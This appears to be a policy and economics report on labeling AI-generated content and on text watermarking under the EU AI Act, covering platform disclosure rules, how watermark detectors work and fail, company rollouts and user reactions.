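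Systems that rely on creators to declare AI use can miss deceptive videos, as a case from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran shows. A Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI video of ruined buildings in Haifa, which received more than 700,000 views. The page was eligible to earn money from its viewers, and its operators had no reason to tell them that the footage was fake. Six users reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label and criticized the company for depending too much on self-disclosure.

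When a label does appear, few people look for more details. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, "AI info" labels appeared on Instagram screens more than a trillion times, and users clicked or otherwise acted on them more than 60 million times, or about six actions per 100,000 appearances. People may well read the two words without clicking.

### The price of admitting it

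The evidence suggests that disclosure harms creators modestly in most cases and substantially in a few, even though viewers give it so little attention.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge professors, analysts, designers and others who disclose using AI in their work. Participants consistently trusted them less than people who disclosed nothing, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Creators therefore keep more trust by disclosing than by being exposed, and keep the most by staying silent if nobody ever finds out.

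The experiments measured trust, which may not predict clicks. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* describes a *Journal of Consumer Research* study of real TikTok posts, in which posts with an AI disclosure received 7 to 8 percent fewer likes than comparable posts without one. Creators who disclose may differ from those who don't, though the researchers also ran eight experiments to support the result. Another study, from 2025, found no significant overall change in engagement.

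Disclosing AI use can reduce sales much more. Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned customers to sales calls from chatbots or from people. The chatbots sold as well as skilled staff when customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, but purchases fell by about 80 percent when the chatbot identified itself at the start. Buying something is a bigger commitment than watching a video, so most creators' losses will probably be closer to TikTok's few percent.

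Some companies seem to have decided that labeling isn't worth it. Capterra's *Should Marketers Label AI-Generated Content on Social Media?* reports a survey of more than 1,600 marketers, whose companies used AI for 39 percent of their social media content on average. Fewer than a third consistently labeled it.

### Demoting AI or demoting concealment

Platforms can add to the drawbacks of disclosure or offset them. Like YouTube, TikTok promises on its help page that a label won't affect distribution, according to GearBriefly's *TikTok AI Labels* (2026). *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* notes that Spotify does not demote music for responsible AI disclosure.

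These promises don't cover what viewers choose for themselves. In late 2025 TikTok announced a test of a setting that lets people see less AI content, and AI Directory reports that Pinterest and DeviantArt have similar controls. If such a setting relies on labels, a creator who discloses AI use will reach fewer of the viewers who turn it on than one who hides it, even if the platform keeps its promise.

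Instagram has tried to reverse this incentive. Since August 31, 2026, accounts built around an AI-generated person have had to carry an "AI-generated profile" label or lose their place in recommendations, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). Labeled accounts keep their reach, and those that lost it can regain it by adding the label or winning an appeal. On December 2, Meta said it would also reduce the reach of creators on Facebook and Instagram who don't disclose realistic AI content, as Bell reported in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* (2026).

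This seems a better design than demoting all AI content, which would punish creators who disclose their AI use. But it works only if Meta can find the creators who don't. Indicator found half a dozen synthetic influencers with about a million Instagram followers between them, and most of the accounts didn't disclose that they were AI-generated. Nearly all the influencers had profiles on a site that sells explicit pictures, so their creators had a strong reason to make them seem human.

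### Three creators and an imperfect detector

The model by Wu and colleagues shows how these pressures combine. In the earlier example, AI work is as good as human work. Suppose an ordinary piece earns $1,000, of which the platform keeps $300. AI production costs $250 and human production costs $500, so a creator who avoids AI makes $200.

What the other creators make depends on their audience. Suppose a photojournalist's viewers value labeled AI content at 30 percent of its unlabeled value, a travel vlogger's viewers at 60 percent and a fantasy animator's at 90 percent. The platform requires creators to disclose AI use but doesn't yet penalize those who fail to.

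| Creator | No AI | AI, disclosed | AI, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photojournalist | $200 | −$40 | $131 |
| Travel vlogger | $200 | $170 | $232 |
| Fantasy animator | $200 | $380 | $332 |

The last column averages two outcomes for a vlogger who hides AI use. There is a 40 percent chance that the detector misses it and the video earns the full $1,000. Otherwise the platform adds a label, and viewers value the video at 60 percent of $1,000, less a fifth of that because they feel deceived, which leaves $480. The weighted average is $688, and the vlogger keeps $232 after the platform's cut and the production cost.

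The photojournalist avoids AI, the animator discloses it and the vlogger hides it. Hiding AI use appeals to creators like the vlogger, whose viewers dislike AI enough that a label would hurt the creator, but not enough that being found out would be disastrous.

Now suppose the platform takes $200 off the revenue of any hidden AI piece it catches. The creator bears $140 of that, which averages $84 per hidden piece at a 60 percent chance of detection. The vlogger now earns $148 by hiding AI use, still earns $170 by disclosing it, and earns $200 by working without AI, so the vlogger gives up AI. A creator whose viewers value labeled content at 70 percent would instead switch from hiding to disclosing.

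With these numbers, a better detector, right about 74 percent of the time, would stop all creators from hiding AI use even without a penalty. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that leading detectors often score below 80 percent, so that accuracy is not far out of reach.

In the March audit, though, Instagram detected one image in seven. At that rate and with no penalty, all three creators, including the animator, would do best by hiding their AI use. The penalty needed to stop all concealment would rise from about $110 to about $2,000, twice what an ordinary piece earns. Meta doesn't require labels on images, so that rate is only a rough guide to a creator's chance of getting away with an undeclared video. Still, these figures suggest that deleting a single post is too weak a deterrent when detection is poor. A penalty on the whole account, such as YouTube's suspension of persistent offenders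 from its revenue-sharing program, is more likely to work.

Heavy penalties also make detection errors more harmful. The model's detector has the same error rate for human and AI work, so at 60 percent accuracy it would flag 40 percent of human-made pieces. Wu and colleagues assume those creators can clear themselves through a free appeal, but a real appeal takes time, and a video may earn most of its money in its first few days.

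### When the platform gains from the rule

Wu and colleagues also ask when a platform would choose to require disclosure. The platform takes a share of revenue but gets none of what creators save by using AI, so it loses money when a creator switches to AI to save $250 and viewers like the result less. Requiring disclosure discourages some of these switches, but it also puts labels on good AI work that would have earned its full value without them.

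They conclude that the duty to declare AI use raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both intermediate. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with the penalty set to maximize the platform's profit. Human work still earns $1,000 and costs $500.

| Value of an AI piece with no label | Cost of making it with AI | Average revenue, no duty | Average revenue, duty to disclose |
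|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $250 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,200 | $250 | $939 | $964 |
| $1,500 | $250 | $1,068 | $1,049 |
| $1,200 | $25 | $840 | $825 |
| $1,200 | $450 | $1,024 | $1,015 |

When an AI piece is worth only $600, nobody uses AI, so the duty to declare it changes nothing. When a piece is worth $1,500, nearly everyone would use AI without the duty, and the labels destroy more value than the rule saves by discouraging unpopular AI work. The same happens when AI costs almost nothing, because most creators use it with or without the duty. When AI saves only $50, most creators who choose it have audiences that accept it, so there is little unpopular AI work to discourage and the extra labels are mainly a loss.

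The differences are small, and "optimal" here means only most profitable for the platform. In the earlier example, where AI and human work are equally good, requiring creators to declare AI use raises the platform's average income per piece from $268 to $281 but cuts the creators' profit from $274 to $245. The model does not separately account for viewers' interest in knowing what is real, which is the usual reason for a labeling law.

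Platforms haven't relaxed enforcement, although the model predicts they will. In 2026 YouTube added detection and Meta added penalties. One reason may be that viewers complained. Instagram said people dislike discovering that the seemingly real person in a profile is AI-generated, according to PYMNTS's *Instagram Looks to Limit AI-Created Accounts Posing as Human*. Another reason may be government pressure, which the model leaves out.

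The audits are more consistent with the prediction that, once AI content is valuable, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit because it labels work that viewers would have enjoyed more without a label. That would give platforms a reason to neglect detection. But technical problems would produce the same poor results, and the audits can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Influencers who hide their sponsors

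Social platforms have faced a similar problem with paid posts. In many countries, an influencer who is paid to praise a face cream must disclose it. Followers usually can't tell from the post itself that it was paid for, and they may trust the praise less when they know.

*How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) analyzed more than 100 million Twitter posts about brands and estimated that 96 percent of the sponsored ones carried no disclosure. That share fell only slightly over time, even though regulators increased enforcement. The estimate depends on how well the method recognizes hidden advertising, and it covers only Twitter. But it would have to be far too high to change the conclusion that most influencers ignored the rule.

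Hidden AI use can be harder to prove than hidden sponsorship, because a sponsored post usually leaves a contract and a payment that an investigator can demand to see, while someone who generates a video at home may have no such records. But a platform can scan every upload for a watermark, and no regulator can check every contract. If providers mark their output reliably and platforms look for the marks, creators should find it harder to hide AI use than to hide a sponsor.

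Better detection by platforms could push the creators who most want to hide AI use toward unlabeled providers. A watermark does little harm to an influencer while Instagram ignores it, but the harm is much greater once Instagram might stop recommending the account because of the watermark.

### India makes platforms check the answers

Amendments to India's internet rules that took effect on February 20, 2026, require social media services with more than five million registered users in the country to ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated, use technical measures to check the answer, and label content that proves to be synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post.

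An earlier draft of the rule would have required the label to cover at least 10 percent of a picture. The government dropped that minimum, and the final rule requires only a prominent label, which leaves platforms some room to make it easy to miss.

The effect of India's rule is still unclear. Indicator ran its second audit only weeks after the rule took effect, and the rates for each platform are not specific to India. A fair test would be to post the same unlabeled AI videos from accounts in India and in a country without such a rule, then compare how many get labels.

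The duty to check creators' answers goes further than the platforms' own rules, but platforms have to meet it with the same tools. If a creator answers "no" and the file carries a watermark that the platform can read, the platform can easily catch the lie. If the creator used a generator that leaves no mark, the platform has to rely on a detector that may be wrong. Fear of liability could then lead it to label anything doubtful, as businesses in California did with chemical warnings, and it would label some genuine footage as AI.

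## The European marking duty and how AI companies met it

India's rule makes platforms responsible for catching AI content that creators fail to declare, which is much easier when the file already carries a mark. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

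Deployers have a narrower duty. They must disclose two kinds of AI content to the people who see it. One is a deepfake, which the Act defines as an image, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. The other is text that informs the public about a matter of public interest.

The estate agent's picture of an empty flat with furniture added by AI could well count as a deepfake, because it shows a real place and looks like an ordinary photograph. The provider must mark the file, and the agent would have to tell flat hunters that AI altered it. If a chatbot also writes the description of the flat, the provider must mark the text, but the agent probably doesn't have to label it. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, notes that the EU's list of public-interest topics doesn't automatically include ordinary marketing, though public reports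 that touch on consumer safety or public health need more careful checking. People who use AI outside their work have no labeling duty.

A news article written entirely by AI needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An obviously artistic or satirical deepfake needs only a discreet notice. Providers don't have to mark standard editing that leaves the user's material substantially unchanged. European Commission guidelines exempt source code, according to KIberblick's *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (2026), and Information Age reports an exception for "very short text".

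The provider's duty to embed a mark and the deployer's duty to label content are only loosely connected, although ComplianceHub.Wiki describes them as a chain in which the deployer makes the provider's mark visible to the public. A deployer must label a deepfake even if the generator left no mark, and most marked text never falls under the labeling duty. The European rule will therefore produce far more hidden marks than visible labels, so its effect depends heavily on who runs the detectors that read the marks.

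### Deadlines, fines and a code to sign

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), systems that entered the European market on or after that date had to comply immediately, and deployers' duties also began that day. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers of older systems until 2 December to start marking. Ball notes that most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer qualified for the extra four months.

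A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Member states apply the Act's general penalties, and the Commission can directly fine providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots.

The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, so the Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but Article 50 binds companies either way. About 190 organizations have signed, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the French company Mistral has signed the part on marking and detection. The Code calls for two independent layers, a watermark in the content and C2PA metadata in the file. Text pasted into an email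 loses the file's metadata but can keep the watermark.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A text must be about 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 English words, for a detector to check it usefully. Mistral marks shorter passages too, but warns that detection is unreliable for them. The agent's 100-word description of the flat would be too short, as would many emails, product reviews and social media posts.

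### How a key settles a word choice

The simple watermark described at the start of the report favors words from a secret list, so it slightly changes how the model writes. Claude's watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could equally be "overcast" or "grey", and an ordinary model uses a random number to pick one. A watermarked model calculates that number from a secret key and the previous few words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation.

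Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, proposed the first method of this kind in 2022. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to come next, and the key and the preceding words give them the numbers 0.83 and 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model picks "overcast" because its number is higher. In another sentence, different preceding words might give them 0.22 and 0.67, and the model would pick "grey". Over many sentences, the model picks each word half the time, just as it would without a watermark.

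The method also works when one word is more likely than the other. The model raises each word's number to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest result. A word with a 90 percent chance is still picked 90 percent of the time.

To check a text, the detector recalculates the number for each word. In unmarked text the numbers average 0.5, because the writer didn't know the key. If every word was a choice between two equally likely candidates, the numbers in marked text average about 0.67, since each is the higher of two random numbers. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would average that much over 100 such choices, but about one in 30 would over 10 choices.

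Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and which runs a more elaborate contest between the candidate words. Google marked some of the answers from its chatbot, Gemini, and found no statistically significant difference between users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked answers. People who compared the two kinds of answer side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic's plans led to complaints that watermarks would spoil AI writing, but experts rejected those complaints, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. So for most users, the harm from the mark, L, doesn't include worse answers.

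A watermark can reduce variety, though. If the key and the preceding words determine every choice, a user who asks the same question twice may get the same wording. OpenAI's method, textGrain, leaves some of the choice to chance. Xiang Li, the first author of its technical report, gave a simplified example to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In the example, a model without the watermark is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, and the model can still choose either under any single key.

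A stronger signal uses up more of this freedom, so OpenAI limits how much of it the watermark may use. Mistral protects variety differently, by switching between several hidden sets of keys, as its *Keyrings and TextOrca* explains.

### Where the signal runs out

A text watermark can only be embedded where the model could have chosen a different word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica". The detector still scores that word, but the score is as likely to be low as high. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) gives a similar example from Shakespeare, in which a model quoting "To be, or not to be" has no other words to choose from.

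If only 10 words in a 100-word passage were free choices, the average in the earlier example would rise from 0.5 to only about 0.52, and more than a quarter of unmarked passages would score at least that high. A detector can recover some of the signal by giving less weight to words that were almost certain to appear. Mistral's detector, TextOrca, bases its weights on word probabilities.

Computer code has the same problem as factual text, though comments inside the code leave more room for a mark.

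Software developers can also weaken a watermark through ordinary settings. "Temperature" controls how often a model departs from the most likely words, and a low temperature leaves fewer word choices for embedding the watermark. Anthropic warns that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings. Mistral's watermark also weakens when a developer asks for structured output, such as a table of data for another program.

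Light editing also leaves little room for a watermark, because only the words Claude changes can carry it. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of an email, a detector will often find nothing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that press offices could add an AI watermark to their own drafts by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. The risk is real for translation, because Claude chooses every word, but small for a spelling check.

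Mistral says its detector may flag a whole document when AI generated only part of it. A positive result therefore indicates that AI generated some of the text, but not how much.

### What OpenAI's detector finds

OpenAI has published detection rates for its text watermark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector, set to a false positive rate of 1 percent, found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

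Editing a passage reduces detection much more than short length does. In a separate test on 400-token passages, the detector found 92 percent of the marks before any changes, 66 percent after testers replaced 10 percent of the words with synonyms, and 17 percent after they replaced 25 percent.

Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 student essays of about 300 words, and 20 of the students pasted in marked ChatGPT text unchanged. At these rates, the detector would catch 19 of the 20 (95 percent) but also flag about 10 of the other 980, so about one accusation in three would be false. If the 20 students first replaced a quarter of their words, the detector would catch only three or four of them and still flag about 10 others. Li told 樊 that the watermark is mainly useful against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged. OpenAI cites the risk of errors as a reason to keep the detector off the public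 web.

A stricter setting would reduce false accusations against honest students but miss more marks. Mistral reports that its detector finds 91 to 95 percent of marks with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, which would mean about one false accusation in the example. Results depend on the length and subject of the test passages, so this doesn't prove that Mistral's watermark is better than OpenAI's. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID, but it gave no figures for that comparison.

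These figures also help estimate r, the share of marks lost, in the earlier formula for M, the marked share of AI output. The formula used an illustrative r of 0.2. If we count only marks that a detector can find, OpenAI's detector already misses that share in unedited 200-token psychology passages. If every user replaced a quarter of the words in a 400-token passage, r would be 0.83, and M would fall from 0.68 to about 0.15. The real value of r will be somewhere between 0.2 and 0.83, because most users have no reason to reword an answer just to avoid detection.

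Commercial AI detection programs, such as Pangram, have no watermark key, so they infer a text's origin from its style, including stock constructions that AI often uses. This lets them check text from a generator that leaves no watermark. OpenAI released a program of this general kind and withdrew it in 2023.

### What each company marks

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found no text watermark in Claude or ChatGPT. OpenAI had developed one but held it back, partly because people could tamper with it and because it might stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. Google was already marking Gemini's text. By early December 2026, the situation had changed considerably.

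| Company | Text marked by default | What customers can change | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, worldwide, in its apps and API | No way to turn it off | Approved organizations and some business customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU | API customers anywhere can turn it on | Approved researchers and expert organizations |
| xAI | Grok's API, in all regions | Team administrators can turn it off | Unclear |
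| Google | Most AI-generated text | Unclear | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, as of late 2025 |
| Mistral | Vibe, its AI assistant | API customers can turn it on | Anyone with a Mistral API key |

An API lets other companies build a model into their own products, so people may use Claude or Grok through a writing tool, a customer service system or a search engine without opening the provider's own app.

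Anthropic has gone furthest. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks on 19 models, including several that predate the law. The watermarks also apply when customers use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

OpenAI announced its plan on October 5. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". OpenAI introduced the mark for ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex, over the following weeks, and by December 7 KIberblick described ChatGPT in the EU as already marked. The plan covers "eligible" text, but OpenAI didn't publish the criteria.

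xAI, which now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, started marking text from Grok's API on November 7. IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026) reports that the company made the change in response to the European law but applied it in every region. Administrators of a customer's team can turn it off for an individual model, and SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking* confirms that there is an opt-out.

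Mistral waited until December 2, the last day of the grace period. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is always on in Vibe. It is off by default in the API and in Studio, where customers build their own AI systems, because some may prefer to add their own marks.

When watermarking is optional in an API, part of the work falls to the customer. For example, a start-up that builds a letter-writing tool on Mistral's API gets no watermark unless its software requests one every time. The start-up may itself count as a provider, which would mean it has its own duty to mark and could be fined. Its users and a regulator can't tell from reading the letters whether they are marked. Compliance is much simpler when a large provider marks everything, but this takes the decision away from businesses that may have no legal duty to mark.

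The defaults are likely to matter a lot, as they did with cookie banners. A business with a legal duty has a better reason to change a setting than a website visitor does, but a business outside Europe has no such reason. xAI's default will therefore probably lead to more marked text than Mistral's, even though both companies let customers choose.

In early November, Mistral hadn't yet released its marks, and OpenAI's API customers had to turn marking on themselves. Andrew Curran, who follows AI governance, therefore overstated the case when he said at the time that ChatGPT in North America was the only model still without a text watermark.

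It is also unclear whether the main Chinese services, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, were watermarking their text by the December deadline. As of October, Chinese universities including Tsinghua and Peking were still researching statistical watermarks and had tested some in simulations on Chinese models, according to 樊. China's own rules rely on metadata for the hidden mark.

### Who can run a detector

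The public can check many AI files for marks, but very little AI text. OpenAI has a public web tool for images and audio, and Anthropic has a free checker for the metadata on Claude's files. Mistral's public page also checks files, although other C2PA tools may label Mistral's signature "untrusted" because the company isn't on the standard's list of trusted signers. Most people can't test text for Claude's or ChatGPT's mark. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) makes the same complaint.

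Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organizations and European civil society groups, all of whom must apply. Businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law can also get access. OpenAI decides who gets access case by case, and its detector reports only whether it finds a mark, without identifying the user or revealing the conversation.

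Li argues that access should be restricted because an open detector would help people remove the mark. They could submit a text, reword a few sentences and submit it again until the detector found nothing. Even with wider access, Li would limit who can use the detector and how often.

The argument is sound, but secrecy protects a text watermark only modestly. Replacing a quarter of the words in a 400-token passage defeats OpenAI's detector about five times in six, even without access to the detector. The restriction also prevents honest readers, whom the law is meant to inform, from checking text. Aaronson told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. Mistral lets any API customer check text, which will be a useful test of whether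 broader access leads to much more watermark removal.

Each detector recognizes only its own company's mark, because every company has its own key and often its own method. As Silicon Canals puts it, "There is no single EU watermark". Even a journalist at an approved newsroom therefore has to apply to several companies and run several checks on a suspicious statement. If five detectors each had a false positive rate of 1 percent and made their errors independently, about 5 percent of unmarked texts would set off at least one of them.

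A study of text marking from the European Commission (2026) calls existing techniques promising and judges them against five requirements drawn from Article 50. The companies' watermarks do fairly well on effectiveness, which is how well a technique identifies AI text, when passages are long and unedited. They do worse on robustness to editing. They are weakest on access, which is how easily people can check a mark, and interoperability, which is whether one approach could work across all providers.

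A platform could partly solve this for readers by running every company's detector on each post and adding visible labels itself. It would need agreements with all the providers, and most posts would still be too short to check.

### Compliance before any known fine

European authorities have been able to enforce the new duties since 2 August, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna of the law firm WH Partners. It is unclear whether any of them has opened a case under Article 50. The marking duty did not apply to older systems until 2 December, so before then a regulator could act only against newer systems or against deployers.

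The timing of the announcements suggests that the law was enough to make the large companies comply. Anthropic wrote that it was adding watermarks to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI had its own method for at least a year without using it, then introduced it in Europe two months before the deadline. These companies sell to European businesses and have a lot of revenue to lose, whereas XVideos had less to fear from the American age-check laws.

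Enforcement will be harder against smaller providers and companies with little presence in Europe. An inspector can see whether a restaurant has posted its hygiene grade by looking in the window, but needs the provider's detector to tell whether a chatbot's text has a watermark. If the provider doesn't supply one, the inspector may have no way to check. Requiring providers to supply a working detector is therefore almost as important to enforcement as requiring them to mark their output.

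### A European rule outside Europe

Companies sometimes apply a strict European rule to all their customers because one product is cheaper to run than two. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. The text watermarks are a partial example, and they show how much the effect depends on each company's convenience.

Anthropic says it marks Claude's text everywhere because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and it is still evaluating other approaches. A user in Ohio therefore gets watermarked text because of a European law. Article 50 doesn't require Anthropic to keep marking text for customers with no connection to Europe, so that user could lose the watermark if Anthropic found a good way to separate European traffic.

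OpenAI's rollout shows that it can limit the watermark to one region, at least in its own apps. The company said it was not making the watermark "a global default at launch" and wanted to learn from real-world use. It may extend the watermark to other regions later, or it may decide that the European version has caused too many errors or complaints.

Google is an exception because it marked text before the law required it, but its example had little influence on its rivals until the European deadline approached. So far, the technology and, for some products, the default setting seem to have spread beyond Europe, but the legal duty has not. An American business that turns off Grok's watermark for purely American customers therefore doesn't break the European rule by doing so.

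The rule has also produced shared tools. Mistral has released a watermarking system as open-source software, and OpenAI plans to do the same with textGrain. Once the software is free and adds little delay, providers elsewhere can less easily object that marking is too expensive or too slow. A government that wants a similar law can cite working products but not an agreed standard, because the companies still can't read one another's marks.

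These different defaults could help test whether a hidden watermark drives users away. ChatGPT now marks text for users in Europe but not in the United States, while Claude marks it in both places. If the watermark drives people away, ChatGPT use should fall in Europe relative to the United States, and Claude should lose users in both.

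## Whether ChatGPT and Claude users leave over a watermark

OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, more than three years before Europe's marking duty began. Nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. The Wall Street Journal reported the figure from internal documents in August 2024, and Willison (2024) quotes the passage in *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. In the same survey, 69 percent of users expected cheating-detection technology to lead to false accusations.

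Another survey OpenAI commissioned that month found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. The two results are compatible, because a teacher may want a detector for her students' essays and still dislike having a mark on the worksheets she makes with ChatGPT.

### The watermark OpenAI didn't release

By August 2024, OpenAI had debated its text watermark for about two years, with staff torn between transparency and keeping users. The tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the Journal, in an extract reprinted in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Grapples With Unreleased AI Detection Tool Amid Cheating Concerns* (2024) reports that the tool was 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT had written enough of the text.

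OpenAI's public explanation didn't mention losing users. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company said that people acting in bad faith could easily get around the watermark, and it repeated its concern about people who write in a second language. It also warned that even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text, and said it had put images and audio first because it considered them riskier. TechSpot quoted a spokesperson who called this a "deliberate approach", but TechSpot itself thought the survey was probably the main reason for the delay.

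The documents show that the survey was part of the debate, but not how much it influenced the outcome. OpenAI's later actions are more informative. In 2026 it introduced a text watermark in Europe, even though moderate editing still defeats the detector and people still write in second languages. The main change was a law that also bound its rivals. This suggests that competition had mattered in 2024, although the law also brought a risk of fines, and the technology may have improved.

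### Using it less and leaving

BGR reported that about a third of users would stop using ChatGPT, but in the survey they had only said they would use it less. Their answer doesn't show how much less. If 30 percent of users each cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by 3 percent, and if they each cut it by half, total use would fall by 15 percent.

As the Journal reported it, the question also left out whether the rival was as good as ChatGPT or cost the same. Respondents could ignore the quality they would give up (Q in the switching condition) and the trouble of moving (S).

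Polls about advertising show how unreliable such answers can be. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that 83 percent of 409 people who use AI tools to find answers said they would keep using the free versions if they carried ads. But SmarterX's *83% of Professionals Willing to Switch AI Models Due to Ads* reported that 82.5 percent of 80 professionals in an informal poll said they would rethink their use of a tool if ads became permanent. The samples and wording differed. It is easy to agree to "rethink" something, and free users may see ads as a fair exchange for free access.

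### Two companies and one watermark

A modest loss of customers can stop a company from marking its text voluntarily. Suppose two companies, A and B, each earn $100 million a month from their chatbots, and a watermark costs $1 million a month to run. If only one company marks its text, 30 percent of its users take a third of their work to the other, and a tenth of its revenue goes with them. If both companies mark their text, users have no reason to move. The table shows what each company would earn per month.

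| | B marks | B doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | A: $99 million, B: $99 million | A: $89 million, B: $110 million |
| **A doesn't mark** | A: $110 million, B: $89 million | A: $100 million, B: $100 million |

A earns $11 million more by not marking, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither company marks.

The table leaves out the people who lose, such as teachers, editors and other readers. If being able to check text is worth $5 million a month to them, watermarking by both companies would be worth more than the $2 million it costs the companies. But these readers aren't paying for the chatbots. The situation differs slightly from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer that they both cooperate, because here both companies are a little better off without watermarks.

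A rule that binds both companies reduces the cost of complying from $11 million a month to $1 million, because a company that watermarks its text no longer loses customers to the other. But each could gain $11 million a month by secretly breaking the rule, so to deter this, the expected penalty must be larger than that gain.

Europe's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover would be $36 million for a company of this size, which would gain $132 million from a year without marking. Even if regulators always caught the company, one fine a year would be enough to deter it only if marking alone moved less than 2 percent of revenue. The large AI companies complied anyway, perhaps because they feared repeated fines or lost contracts, or because they expected far fewer customers to leave than the survey implied.

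This simple model doesn't easily explain why Google marked Gemini's text before the law required it. One explanation is that few users knew. If nobody leaves, marking costs only $1 million in the example, and a company might pay that to keep its own output out of the text it trains future models on. Hale (2026) reports in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT in June 2026, so the watermark didn't prevent growth.

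The rule also can't stop customers from moving to a third company it doesn't cover. If that company's chatbot is just as good, A and B could each still lose a tenth of their revenue.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been roughly in the position of company A when only A watermarks its text. It watermarks Claude's text everywhere, while ChatGPT had no text watermark until the autumn and still has none by default in the United States. This is close to the situation in OpenAI's survey, except that the watermarked product is Claude instead of ChatGPT.

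### The cancellations in August

Anthropic announced the watermark in the week of August 10, and people on X reacted immediately. Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates* quotes Forbes, which described a "firestorm" among users who feared a permanent "scarlet letter" on their writing. By August 14, Business Insider had found dozens of people on X who said they had canceled Claude subscriptions because of the watermark. It interviewed four people who had canceled, some of whom supplied proof.

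*Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes interviews about Anthropic's watermark plan. A Czech freelance developer who used Claude to review code and translate feared that a mark would make clients question who had done the work or trigger penalties in his contracts. A consultant in the US state of Georgia worried about marks on business documents that he had written himself and only edited with Claude. A man who works in public policy was concerned that even a translation or a corrected citation might leave a mark in academic and professional settings with strict rules on AI.

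The users were afraid of how somebody else would interpret a positive result, and their reasons had little to do with the quality of Claude's answers. This is the harm called L in the switching condition. They expected it but hadn't reported experiencing it, since none of them said that a client had found a mark. The risk was probably smaller for the consultant, who only edited with Claude, than for the developer, whose translations carry a full watermark.

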